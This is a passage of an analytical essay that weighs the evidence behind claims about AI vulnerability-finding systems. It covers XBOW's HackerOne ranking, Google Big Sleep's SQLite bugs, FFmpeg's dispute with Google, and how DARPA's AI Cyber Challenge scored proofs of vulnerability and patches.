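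XBOW's choice of targets also helped its ranking. HackerOne offered hundreds of thousands of possible targets, and XBOW built a scoring system to pick those with the best expected return. It also grouped near-identical websites to avoid repeating work. Human finders choose their targets too, so this was not improper, but it means XBOW and its human competitors were not attempting the same tasks.

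Many of the programmes were vulnerability disclosure programmes (VDPs), which do not pay, so experienced bug hunters have little reason to spend time on them. XBOW says VDPs account for most of its 303 triaged reports, so at least 152 of its 433 accepted reports must have gone to them. XBOW never claimed to lead in earnings, and the essay says it had earned less than $40,000 since opening its account in February 2024. Even if all of that came from the 433 accepted reports, the average was at most about $92 per report.

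Acceptance rates varied widely between programmes. A Hacker News user counted 22 valid reports out of 24 closed at Disney (92 per cent) and 3 out of 43 at AT&T (7 per cent). Other users explained that Disney pays no bounties and covers many more systems, while AT&T's exclusions disqualify many reports. Dolan-Gavitt also pointed to excluded flaws and duplicates. The same AI system produced both rates, so XBOW's overall acceptance rate depends heavily on which programmes it chose.

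The leaderboard does not factor in cost. De Moor told CyberScoop that the system's bounties had so far totaled less than the cost of running it, but he gave no amount. A person who kept losing money on bug hunting would presumably stop, whereas a start-up can treat the loss as research or marketing.

The leaderboard also does not record what a finder missed. XBOW could have found nearly every flaw in the websites it tested, or only a small fraction, and still ranked first. Several Hacker News users wanted to know how many suspected flaws XBOW's staff threw out before submission, but the company has not said. De Moor told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0 and 10 per cent, depending on the type of flaw, but a percentage is hard to use without the number of findings it is based on.

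Tests of several tools on the same target are more informative. In *Hacktron vs. XBOW and Aikido*, Pedhapati describes one by the security firm Doyensec, in which XBOW reported 25 flaws in an open-source program called Fider and 24 were real. Aikido, a rival product, reported 19, of which 17 were real. Aikido sponsored the comparison, so it had no motive to flatter XBOW. Pedhapati then ran his own company's tool on the same version of Fider and counted 27 real flaws among the 31 it reported. If he and Doyensec counted in the same way, XBOW missed at least three. On this evidence, XBOW's later product is very precise, since 96 per cent of the flaws it reported were real, but one program is a small sample and no human tester took part.

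### After the leaderboard

XBOW announced in August 2025 that it had also come first in the global ranking for the second quarter. Waisman wrote that this proved AI could perform "at the highest level of security research" and that XBOW's founding question was "decisively answered". The company would now concentrate on testing customers' software before release and keep HackerOne for trying out experimental features. He said XBOW was meant to support human testers, not replace them.

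Waisman's conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. First place showed that XBOW could earn more points than any person over one quarter. The highest level of security research also includes finding the subtle flaws that the validators handle badly. Waisman himself said that human testers would be free to pursue flaws such as those specific to one application.

Later reports disagree about whether XBOW kept its lead. Krebs on Security (2026) wrote in March that XBOW had ranked at or near the top of HackerOne for the past year. The essay from early 2026 found that mostly the same freelancers led bug bounty leaderboards as before XBOW's campaign. Many of them now used AI but still did most of the work themselves. Both reports may be right, because HackerOne had separated companies from individuals in the meantime.

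A high ranking now also requires fewer accepted reports, at least among businesses. FireCompass, another maker of AI testing agents, says in *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) that it reached third place on HackerOne's US board for businesses. It submitted 150 reports between April and June, and programmes accepted 19, or 12.7 per cent. XBOW's comparable rate was 41 per cent. Another 58 of FireCompass's reports, 39 per cent, were duplicates, against 20 per cent of XBOW's. One possible reason is that more tools now find the same flaws, though the two systems and their targets also differ. Unlike XBOW, FireCompass published its budget, which included human oversight.

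The best evidence against the charge that XBOW finds only minor flaws came from outside HackerOne. In March 2026, Microsoft credited XBOW with finding CVE-2026-21536, a flaw in the Microsoft Devices Pricing Program that could let an attacker run code remotely. *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* (Waisman, 2026) describes it as one of the most severe in that month's set of fixes. Krebs on Security gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10 and reports that XBOW found it without source code. Microsoft had already repaired the flaw before announcing it.

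## What does a maintainer's fix prove? Google Big Sleep and SQLite

A maintainer's fix shows that the people responsible for a program think its code is wrong. It is much weaker evidence that an attacker could reach the faulty code or do any damage with it. Google's AI agent Big Sleep helped find two well-known bugs in SQLite, and SQLite's developers fixed both. Google called the first bug exploitable and the second critical, but the developers made neither claim.

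### How the agent found the first bug

In August 2024, at the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, Team Atlanta used its LLM-based tool to find a bug in SQLite (IT Brew, 2024). The bug was a null-pointer dereference, in which a program tries to use a memory address that points to nothing and usually crashes. According to Google Project Zero, this result inspired Google's researchers to look for a more serious bug in SQLite.

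Big Sleep is a joint project of Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Attackers often succeed by exploiting flaws similar to ones that developers have already fixed, so the researchers selected recent changes to SQLite's code and gave the agent one of them, together with the developers' note about it. They asked the agent to look for related problems that might remain in the current code. They argued that a definite starting point removes much of the task's ambiguity and suits current language models better than an open-ended search.

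The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The agent read the change and guessed that SQLite was mishandling certain conditions in database queries. Its first test failed because it relied on an extension that its copy of SQLite lacked. The agent searched the code for a built-in substitute, rewrote the test and eventually crashed the program, though through a slightly different bug from the one it had been pursuing. Its explanations had been vague until then, but with a crash to study, it worked out the cause and wrote a summary that the researchers considered almost ready to send.

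### What was wrong with the code

SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero and uses −1 for the row's identifier. One function did not account for −1. It subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a list of seven entries, so −1 became position −2.

SQLite wrote to position −2 of an array with seven slots. That position is two places before the first slot, outside the array, so SQLite overwrote part of another value that it was about to use. Programmers call this error a stack buffer underflow.

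Google had given the agent a debug build, a version for developers that contains extra checks called assertions. An assertion stops the program when one of the programmers' assumptions is false. Here, an assertion required the column number to be within a valid range. It failed and stopped the program before the overwriting happened, and the agent reported success without observing it.

Ordinary users run a release build, which leaves the assertions out. Google's researchers tested one and found that the write went ahead. They therefore judged the bug "likely exploitable", although they noted that the behaviour would vary with how the program was compiled. At the start of their post they call the bug simply "exploitable", but they report no exploit.

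| Claim | Who vouches for it | Rung |
|---|---|---|
| The debug build halts on a particular input | The agent, and anyone who repeats the test | 1 |
| The code is wrong | SQLite's developers, who fixed it the same day | 1 |
| A release build overwrites memory | Google's researchers | 1, and an argument for 2 |
| An attacker could probably use the error | Google's researchers | 3 |
| Someone has a working exploit | Nobody | 4 |
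| Someone used it against a live system | Nobody; no official release contained the bug | 5 |

Rung 2 is the hardest to settle. The bug was certainly new, since neither SQLite's own tests nor Google's fuzzing service had caught it. But the failed assertion was in SQLite's own code, so the developers had enough reason to fix the bug simply because the program broke a rule they had written.

SQLite publishes a table of CVEs with its developers' comments, and no entry matches this bug. The faulty function belonged to an extension, which the agent ran as part of SQLite's command-line program. The developers describe a 2021 bug in another of that program's extensions as "Not a bug in the core SQLite library", and they might well have said the same about this one.

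### Would a fuzzer have found it?

The input that triggers the bug is short, and people had been fuzzing SQLite for years, so Google Project Zero investigated why fuzzing had missed the bug. Ordinary gaps in the fuzzing setup explained much of the failure. A fuzzer uses a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to part of a larger program. The harness in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, left out the extension with the bug. Another harness contained an older version of the function, from before the bug was introduced. A third had a suitable configuration, but apparently few people used it.

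The researchers then ran AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, on the same command-line program that the agent had tested. They checked that its starting examples contained the necessary keywords, but AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. They also tried making the task easier, for example by adding the keywords to the fuzzer's dictionary, and concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an example very close to one that triggers it. AFL prioritizes inputs that reach new parts of the code, which helped little here.

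AFL's failure to find the bug in 150 CPU-hours is some evidence that the bug was not trivial, but the test was small. A 100-core computer could run it in an hour and a half. Google did not say how much computing the agent used or how many of its runs failed, so we can't compare how the two methods perform given equal computing. AFL is also poorly suited to database queries, as the researchers admitted, because most of the inputs it generates are invalid queries that SQLite rejects immediately.

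The researchers called the results "highly experimental" and thought that a fuzzer designed for the particular target would probably be at least as effective as the agent at finding vulnerabilities.

### A flaw that attackers already knew?

Google made stronger claims in its next SQLite announcement. In July 2025, Google's president of global affairs wrote in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had discovered CVE-2025-6965, a "critical security flaw" that only attackers knew about and might soon use. Walker said that Google had predicted the attack and "cut it off beforehand". He believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil a real attack.

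Big Sleep had clues to work from. In The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson explained that the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not tell which flaw it was. The group passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find the flaw.

Google would not say who the attackers were or what the clues were, and it refused to give SecurityWeek technical details. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* points out that this leaves it unclear what information the agent received and how Google knew an attack was likely. At the time, the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of flaws that attackers have exploited included none in SQLite, although the list is known to be incomplete.

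Outsiders have only Google's word that attackers knew of the flaw. The absence of reported attacks doesn't count against Google, because a prevented attack leaves outsiders little to observe. Google may also have had good reason to keep its clues secret, since publishing them could teach attackers how it watches them. If attackers did have a working exploit, the flaw had reached rung 4, but through their exploit rather than one from Big Sleep.

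The CVE entry is not independent confirmation either, because Google issued it. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-6965 (GCVE-0-2025-6965)* (2025), a copy of the entry kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows that Google credited the discovery to Vlad Stolyarov of its Threat Analysis Group, "with assistance from Google Big Sleep". But Walker's post credits the agent and mentions no individual.

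### How severe was it?

Google scored the severity of CVE-2025-6965 at 7.2 out of 10 on the CVSS scale, which counts as high; "critical" begins at 9.0. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists a critical score of 9.8 beside Google's 7.2. The NVD now gives 7.7.

The scores differ largely because the scorers made different assumptions about the attacker. According to the history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), the 9.8 score is based on an easy attack by someone with no access to the system, while the 7.7 score is based on a difficult attack by someone who already has some access. The 7.7 score is also based on less damage to the secrecy of data and the running of the system.

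Red Hat, which distributes SQLite with its Linux products, rates the flaw "Important rather than Critical" in *CVE-2025-6965* because an attacker would need to send SQLite a particular kind of complex query, and most applications tightly control what reaches the database. The company knew of no evidence that the flaw let anyone run code of their choice. SQLite's developers described the consequence even more mildly, as a read past the end of an array by someone who could already insert their own queries. The Hacker News (2025) printed that description alongside Google's claim that the flaw was critical.

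Later evidence suggests that the flaw deserved some attention. On the day Google published the entry, CISA listed the flaw's exploitation status as "none". By April 2026 the status was "poc" (proof of concept), meaning that a public demonstration existed but CISA knew of no attacks. EPSS, a statistical forecast of whether anyone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, rose from 0.04 per cent in July 2025 to 73 per cent in September 2026. None of these assessments records an actual attack or confirms Google's account of what attackers were planning in 2025.

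### What a fix leaves open

SQLite's developers say they fix all bugs as soon as people report them, usually within a few hours. The same-day repair of the 2024 bug was therefore routine, and we can't judge from its speed how serious the bug was. A new release is slightly better evidence of seriousness, because the developers say they issue one when a bug seems likely to cause trouble for existing applications. They fixed CVE-2025-6965 on 27 June 2025 and released a new version the next day, though they may have had other reasons for the timing.

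The developers object to CVEs mainly over reachability, meaning whether an attacker can get the harmful input to the faulty code. They say every past vulnerability in SQLite required the attacker to run their own queries or to make an application open a malicious database file, and few applications allow either.

Suppose the clinic's website keeps patient records in SQLite. The website's programmers wrote the queries, and patients can only fill in the blanks. Even if a strange query would crash SQLite, a patient can't send it unless the form has a second flaw that lets visitors insert their own queries. An attacker who found that second flaw could already do great harm, for example by tying up the database with a legal query that never finishes, so a crash would give them nothing new. For this reason, SQLite's developers regard almost all the bugs in its CVEs as "just bugs and not true vulnerabilities".

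They have an interest in this view, since a long list of vulnerabilities would embarrass them, and their general rule slightly oversimplifies. Their table includes a 2022 bug that can't be triggered by a query or a malicious file, only by very long inputs to certain programming functions. They also acknowledge that Chrome and Safari let unknown web pages run queries, inside a sandbox that limits the damage. The same bug can thus be harmless in the clinic's website and worth worrying about in a browser, so a fix to SQLite's code doesn't show whether the bug was dangerous in a particular program.

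The table also shows how little a fix may concede:

- The developers repaired a fault in text search that sometimes gave inconsistent results, but they call it a malfunction and not a vulnerability.
- They repaired a memory error that its CVE described as letting attackers run code remotely. They call that description "misinformation", and say that no harm can come of the error as far as anyone knows.
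- They changed the code after someone complained that invalid settings could crash it. Their comment reads "Complaint addressed", which sounds more like settling a dispute than admitting a mistake.

The first two fixes are good evidence for rung 1 but, in the developers' opinion, no evidence for any higher rung. The third may not even show that the developers thought the code was wrong.

A fix is nevertheless better evidence than a CVE alone. In July 2026 SQLite's creator, Hipp (2026), reported in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that dozens of new CVEs described flaws that apparently didn't exist, and that none of the ones people had sampled was valid. He said that MITRE, the non-profit that runs the CVE Program, had published them without contacting SQLite's developers and removed them after several other parties objected. SQLite's table lists six of them as unreproducible and probably "AI hallucinations".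 The CVE Program's rule about reasonable evidence had not kept these entries out, but a developer trying to fix one of the flaws would have discovered that there was nothing to fix.

### FFmpeg's objection

In autumn 2025, FFmpeg's developers publicly argued with Google over a Big Sleep report. FFmpeg is a widely used open-source program for playing and converting video, and the bug was in its code for a video format from LucasArts games. The developers wrote that their patch concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a game from 1995. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, they mocked the report as "CVE slop" and questioned whether trillion-dollar companies should use AI to find flaws in volunteers' code without also supplying fixes.

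FFmpeg's developers did not deny that the bug existed, but they disputed whether it deserved their time and who should fix it. TechSpot reported that Google's system had rated the bug medium-impact and that the developers patched it quickly. FFmpeg said it takes security seriously but depends on volunteers to write its fixes.

The game's age is a weaker reason to dismiss the bug than it seems, because an attacker only needs a victim whose video player will open a file in the old format. SQLite's developers contrast their database with programs that routinely open files from strangers, such as image libraries, and video players do this too. FFmpeg's patch doesn't establish whether this particular bug could have led to anything worse than a crash.

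Project Zero gives developers a fixed period to repair a flaw before it publishes the details. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that this period will shrink to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028. Maintainers will then have less time for such arguments, which gives them one more reason to repair a bug without disputing it.

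### Big Sleep's record to late 2026

Counting everything Big Sleep has found is difficult. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that public figures are too low because CVE entries have no standard tag for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting an entry. The entry for CVE-2025-6965 mentions the agent's part only in a few words of the credits.

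Google says that Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's graphics code and V8 JavaScript engine in 2025. Android Authority reported that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 versions combined. But that total doesn't show how many of the bugs Big Sleep found, because the Chrome team was by then using several AI tools, including a separate system based on Gemini.

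The best figures come from *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026), which compares Big Sleep with Fuzzilli on V8. The comparison also tests the Big Sleep team's 2024 opinion, because Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed specifically for JavaScript engines. Both systems look for bugs in newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously, while Big Sleep reviews new changes once a day and writes a test for each suspected bug. Groß counted their reports from April, when Big Sleep's automatic process began, to September 2026.

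| Reports counted | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 |
| Reports classed as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 |
| Those that led to a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

Whether Big Sleep or Fuzzilli leads depends on how vulnerabilities are counted. Big Sleep's total includes many early reports about configuration problems, which were legitimate but mattered little for security. Fuzzilli's 178 vulnerabilities include many duplicates that the reporting software failed to recognise. In one case the software closed a report on the day it was filed, without any engineer having looked at it, probably because a fix for another report had also stopped this crash. Groß therefore counted a vulnerability only if at least one code change referred to its report. About 47 per cent of Big Sleep's reported vulnerabilities passed this test, against 21 per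 cent of Fuzzilli's.

A fix is a good test here because Groß was counting distinct bugs that needed repair, and a fix is direct evidence of that. But V8's fixes are less independent than SQLite's. Google develops both V8 and Big Sleep, so the engineers who judged the reports were colleagues of the people who built the agent.

Groß calls the result roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. That is a clear advance on 2024, when the team expected a specialised fuzzer to do at least as well. When Groß compared the two systems' bug reports, only 25 per cent of the bugs overlapped, though this method tends to underestimate overlap. Separate experiments with vulnerabilities reported since 2023 found an overlap of roughly 60 per cent. Even on the higher estimate, a large share of the bugs could be found by only one of the two methods, and Groß recommends using both. He could not say which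 finds bugs at lower cost, because Google has not tuned either system for cost and has put less effort into making Big Sleep efficient.

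## How did DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge score bugs and patches?

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a cyber reasoning system earned up to two points for an input that made a program fail and up to six for a patch that repaired the flaw. It did not have to show that an attacker could gain anything from the flaw. It could earn more by matching its inputs to its patches, and it lost part of its score if too many of its submissions were wrong.

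The rules are in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025). Its second version appeared in June 2025, about three weeks before the scored round began.

### What the systems had to do

The organisers started from real open-source projects, such as the data-transfer program curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws in most of them. They set two kinds of challenge. In a full-scan challenge, a system received a project's whole source code and could score for a flaw anywhere in it. In a delta-scan challenge, it also received a set of changes to the code and could score only for flaws that those changes had introduced or exposed. For example, if the changes switched on an old feature that had always contained a flaw, the flaw counted because no input could reach it before.

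*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the winning team's technical report, gives time limits of 12 hours for a full scan and 6 for a delta scan. A system could have up to eight challenges running at once. Its budget was $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models, and anything it submitted after using up either amount didn't count.

Using the organisers' database, Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored challenges (16 full scans and 32 delta scans), while Kim and colleagues list 50. The challenges came from 14 projects in C and 10 in Java, ranging from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The challenges contained 63 flaws that the organisers knew about, including a few real ones that turned up while they were building the challenges. Some challenges had no planted flaw and tested only whether a system could find a real one. Real flaws earned the same points as planted ones.

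DARPA wanted the planted flaws to mimic real mistakes, but not all of them did. Zhang and colleagues describe at least three, including one in curl, as backdoors in the style of hacking competitions. Each contained the word "flag", and a system could fix the flaw just by deleting the backdoor.

A system could also look for planted flaws by comparing the challenge code with the project's public code. In the final, DARPA made this grounds for disqualification, along with attempts to recognise the organisers' coding style. A year earlier, DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) had allowed teams to compare versions freely, because the organisers had rewritten the projects' histories and expected this to make most comparisons less useful.

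The systems also had to judge whether alerts from static analysis, which examines code without running it, described real flaws. The organisers sent out 13 alerts in a standard format called SARIF. Eight described real flaws, so a system could have judged eight correctly by answering "correct" every time, and a good result on this task alone is weak evidence of ability. Systems had to justify each verdict in writing, but only the verdict earned points.

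### How the organisers confirmed a crash

A system claimed a flaw by submitting a proof of vulnerability (PoV), the name of the harness that should receive this input and, where relevant, the sanitizer to use. The organisers' software built the program, ran it on the input and checked whether the program failed.

According to *Two-year Recap*, an account by lkmidas, a member of the finalist team 42-b3yond-6ug, a failure counted if a sanitizer detected it or if the program hung or ran out of memory. An input that only revealed a mistake in the harness earned no points but carried no penalty. If the organisers couldn't reproduce the failure, they counted the submission as inaccurate.

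Zhang and colleagues report that the organisers ran each input 100 times by default. Repetition matters when a failure depends on what the program has already done. One flaw in systemd, which manages services on Linux computers, caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that tried each input only once discarded valid PoVs.

A PoV is therefore a reproducible failure, and it doesn't have to give an attacker any advantage. DARPA defined a vulnerability in the final as a flaw that "enables a harness-reachable crash". This is rung 1 of the ladder. DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge also required systems to exploit flaws.

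The definition counts a crash in a harness, which doesn't establish that any real application would pass on the harmful input, so the SQLite developers' objection about reachability applies here too. The score also ignored severity. Like a valid report on HackerOne, a PoV had the same basic value whether the flaw made the program hang or corrupted its memory.

The definition is strict, however, about flaws that don't cause a crash. The clinic's flaw is one of these, so it would probably have earned nothing in this contest. Sanitizers for Java can turn some silent faults into visible failures, and the planted flaws included command injection, where an attacker gets a program to run commands. But general-purpose sanitizers have the same trouble with access rules as XBOW's validators do.

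### When are two crashes the same flaw?

One flaw can make a program fail in many ways, so the organisers had to group the PoVs before counting flaws. DARPA treated two PoVs as duplicates if they triggered the same flaw. It combined several methods to decide this, including comparing the crashes and using patches that the organisers had designed.

Trail of Bits, the security firm whose system came second, used similar methods to sort its own findings, according to its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. Its system first grouped PoVs with similar stack traces, which list the functions a program was running when it failed. The system then grouped PoVs that the same patch stopped, assuming they had the same cause.

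Both methods make mistakes. The organisers planted five separate memory errors in one function of the networking program Shadowsocks. The errors differed only in their line numbers, and some teams' systems treated them as a single flaw. lkmidas's team tried the organisers' stack-trace comparison and also an AI agent, and found that both grouped unrelated bugs together. One patch can also stop crashes that have different causes. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), lkmidas's team built a system that could repair two or more different bugs with one "super patch".

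The organisers knew the planted flaws in advance but had to infer the real ones from the submissions, so the count of real flaws depends more on how submissions were grouped. DARPA settled the final list of flaws only after the round.

A duplicate PoV earned no extra points and did not reduce accuracy, but it could still lower a system's score, because only the last PoV for each flaw counted and points fell with time. A system that submitted a PoV at the start of a challenge and a duplicate at the deadline received one point instead of two.

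### How the organisers tested a patch

A patch had to pass several checks:

1. The organisers applied it to the challenge's source code.
2. They built the program and its harness.
3. They ran functional tests to check that the program still did its job. A system did not always have access to these tests beforehand.
4. After the deadline, they ran every PoV for the flaw, including those from rival teams and their own. The patch had to stop all the failures.
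5. People reviewed the patches.

The fourth check exists because a patch can block one input without repairing the flaw. Suppose SQLite's developers had responded to the bug Big Sleep found in 2024 by rejecting only the exact query in Google's report. That query would no longer have crashed the program, but a slightly different one would still have reached the faulty function. PoVs from several teams are more likely to include such a query than PoVs from one team.

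This check was harder to pass when a flaw had more PoVs. In DARPA's example, one flaw has five PoVs, from three teams and the organisers, and another has only one. A patch for the second flaw could pass by blocking that single input. Real flaws were more likely to have only one PoV, because the organisers had usually not prepared a PoV for them.

Kim and colleagues explain that each system worked on the organisers' challenges independently. To test patches, the organisers reused PoVs that rivals had submitted for their own points. Curl's maintainer, however, writes in *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025) that competitors could try to "poke holes" in one another's patches, which suggests that the systems attacked patches deliberately. Zhang and colleagues mention such attacks only as an idea for future contests.

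DARPA also banned patches that hid a flaw. A patch could not alter the harness or the functional tests, or help the program avoid a sanitizer. It also could not remove a whole feature to prevent one misuse of it. For example, if a program released the same memory twice, a system could not fix the problem by deleting every instruction that releases memory.

A patch that failed the functional tests earned no points but did not reduce accuracy, since developers routinely revise their code after a failed test. But if a system submitted two patches for one flaw, the organisers normally scored the later one and counted the other as inaccurate.

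These tests could not guarantee that a patch was correct, and Zhang and colleagues found incorrect patches that passed the automatic checks.

### How the points added up

A team's total was the sum of its scores on all the challenges. DARPA calculated each one as follows:

**Challenge score = AM × (VDS + PRS + SAS + BDL)**

AM is the accuracy multiplier. The other four terms are points.

| Part of the score | What earned points | Points |
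|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability discovery score (VDS) | Each distinct flaw with a confirmed PoV | 2 × τ |
| Program repair score (PRS) | Each scoring patch that passed the tests | 6 × τ |
| SARIF assessment score (SAS) | Each correct verdict on an alert | 1 × τ |
| Bundle score (BDL) | Each correct grouping of a PoV, patch or alert for the same flaw | Half the PoV and patch points, plus up to 3 if the bundle includes an alert |

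(lkmidas gives the value of a patch as five points, but DARPA's figure is six.)

The time multiplier, τ, rewards speed:

**τ = 0.5 + time remaining ÷ (2 × total time)**

It falls steadily from 1 at the start of the challenge to 0.5 at the deadline. For an alert, the decline starts when the organisers send it.

A bundle is a system's claim that certain submissions belong together, for example that a patch repairs the flaw behind a particular PoV. An incorrect bundle lost points instead of earning them. Systems could revise their bundles until the deadline without losing points for lateness.

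The accuracy multiplier depends on r, the share of a system's counted submissions on that challenge that were accurate:

**AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴**

| Share of accurate submissions (r) | Accuracy multiplier (AM) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| 0.75 | 0.996 |
| 0.50 | 0.938 |
| 0.25 | 0.684 |
| 0.10 | 0.344 |

A system that was wrong half the time therefore lost only about 6 per cent of its points, while one that was wrong nine times out of ten lost about two thirds.

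A system could earn at most 12 points for a flaw with no alert: two for the PoV, six for the patch and four for the bundle. If it found the flaw but could not repair it, it earned at most two. A team's total therefore mainly measures repair. The discovery score, or the number of flaws proved, is a better measure of how well a system found flaws.

The public AIxCC archive includes the code that calculated the final's scores, so outsiders can also examine how the organisers applied these formulas. They have no comparable way to check HackerOne's ranking.

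### A worked example

Suppose a system makes four submissions on one challenge.

- It submits a PoV with 75 per cent of the time left. The time multiplier is 0.5 + 0.75 ÷ 2 = 0.875, so the PoV earns 2 × 0.875 = 1.75 points.
- It submits a patch at half time. The time multiplier is 0.75, so the patch earns 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 points.
- It correctly bundles the two and earns half their combined points, or 3.125.
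- It submits another PoV, which the organisers cannot reproduce. This earns nothing.

The points total 9.375. Three of the four submissions were accurate, so r is 0.75 and the accuracy multiplier is 1 − 0.25⁴, or about 0.996. The failed PoV therefore lowered the challenge score by only 0.04 points, to about 9.34.

Now suppose a rival's PoV for the same flaw still crashes the patched program. The patch earns nothing and counts as inaccurate. The bundle seems to remain correct, because DARPA's guide requires only that the patch stop the PoV in the same bundle, and it still does. But the bundle is now worth half of 1.75 points, or 0.875. With two of the four submissions accurate, the score falls to about 2.46.

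The organisers may have been stricter in practice. Zhang and colleagues report that seven of the eight incorrect bundles in the final failed because their patches were unsuccessful, although some of those patches may not have stopped even the PoV they came with. If the organisers marked this bundle incorrect, it would lose 0.875 points, only one submission in four would be accurate, and the score would be about 0.60.

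| | Patch succeeds | Patch fails, bundle correct | Patch fails, bundle incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Patch | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Bundle | 3.125 | 0.875 | −0.875 |
| Total points | 9.375 | 2.625 | 0.875 |
| Accuracy multiplier | 0.996 | 0.938 | 0.684 |
| **Challenge score** | **9.34** | **2.46** | **0.60** |

The system found the same flaw in all three cases, but its score drops by about three quarters or more because someone else found an input that its patch didn't cover.

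### Why DARPA scored it this way

Zhang and colleagues explain the weights by how much of a developer's time each submission would save. A patch is worth the most because it gives the maintainer a solution. With a PoV, someone still has to write the patch, and a verdict on an alert saves even less work. A correct bundle saves the maintainer from working out which patch belongs to which crash, while an incorrect one wastes time, so the bundle score can be strongly positive or negative. The researchers include members of finalist teams and of Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest, so they are well placed to know the reasons for the weights but are not neutral judges of them.

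DARPA announced before the final that repairing a flaw would carry three times the weight of finding one. It had also put more emphasis on repair for the semifinal, saying this would help people accept the systems after the contest. FFmpeg's developers later made a similar point about repair when they complained about AI bug reports that arrived without fixes. Finding flaws was still essential in the contest, and Trail of Bits calls proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) the foundation of the scoring because they demonstrate that a flaw can be triggered.

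The accuracy multiplier was meant to deter guessing. Without it, a system could have submitted thousands of speculative patches and collected points for the few that worked, or used the scoring server's replies to learn about the flaws. DARPA still left systems some room to experiment. In the worked example with the successful patch, nine failed PoVs instead of one would have reduced the score to 6.41, and 27 would have reduced it to 3.22.

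DARPA changed several rules after the semifinal.

| Rule | Semifinal (2024) | Final (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Which flaws could a team patch? | Only those for which it had an accepted PoV | Any flaw |
| Which PoVs did a patch have to stop? | One PoV | All PoVs for the flaw, from every team and the organisers |
| What did a team submit with a PoV? | The code change that introduced the flaw and the sanitizer that should detect it | Only the settings needed to run it |
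| Did duplicate PoVs reduce accuracy? | Yes | No |
| How did errors count? | By their number across the whole contest | By their share within each challenge |
| Was there a bonus for variety? | Yes, for finding and patching more types of flaw | No |
| Did speed matter? | Only as a last tie-breaker | Yes, for up to half the points |

The organisers dropped the requirement for a team's own PoV because it had disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, a system could repair suspicious code without first making the program fail. Such a patch could earn up to six points, three times as much as a PoV, as long as the organisers or a rival had a PoV to test it against. Three finalists built systems that tried this, but all three delayed these patches or submitted them only under strict conditions, because a wrong one would reduce their accuracy.

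lkmidas recalls that the final rulings on duplicates and accuracy came after the last practice round. Very close to the deadline, lkmidas's team then added two components to avoid submitting duplicate patches, and found testing them "a nightmare". A team's score therefore partly reflects how well its engineers adapted to the rules.

The change in what teams submitted with a PoV also affected what the points measured. In the semifinal, a system had to identify the code change that introduced the flaw, which required some understanding of the cause. The final dropped this requirement, so an ordinary fuzzer could happen to trigger a crash and earn full points for it without a language model.

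## What do the AI Cyber Challenge results show about the systems?

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems built around language models ran for about six days without human help and found and repaired many flaws in large open-source programs. The results do not reliably show which system was the most capable, because several broke down partway through. An ordinary fuzzer could also have found about half of the planted flaws, and patches that passed every automatic test were often wrong.

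### Results and costs

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. Team Atlanta won the first prize of $4 million, Trail of Bits won the second prize of $3 million, and Theori won the third prize of $1.5 million.

The figures in this table come from Zhang and colleagues. The points not shown are for bundles and for verdicts on alerts.

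| Team | Final score | From PoVs | From patches | Lost to the accuracy penalty | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 0.1 | $57,800 |
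| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 0.3 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 1.1 | $7,800 |

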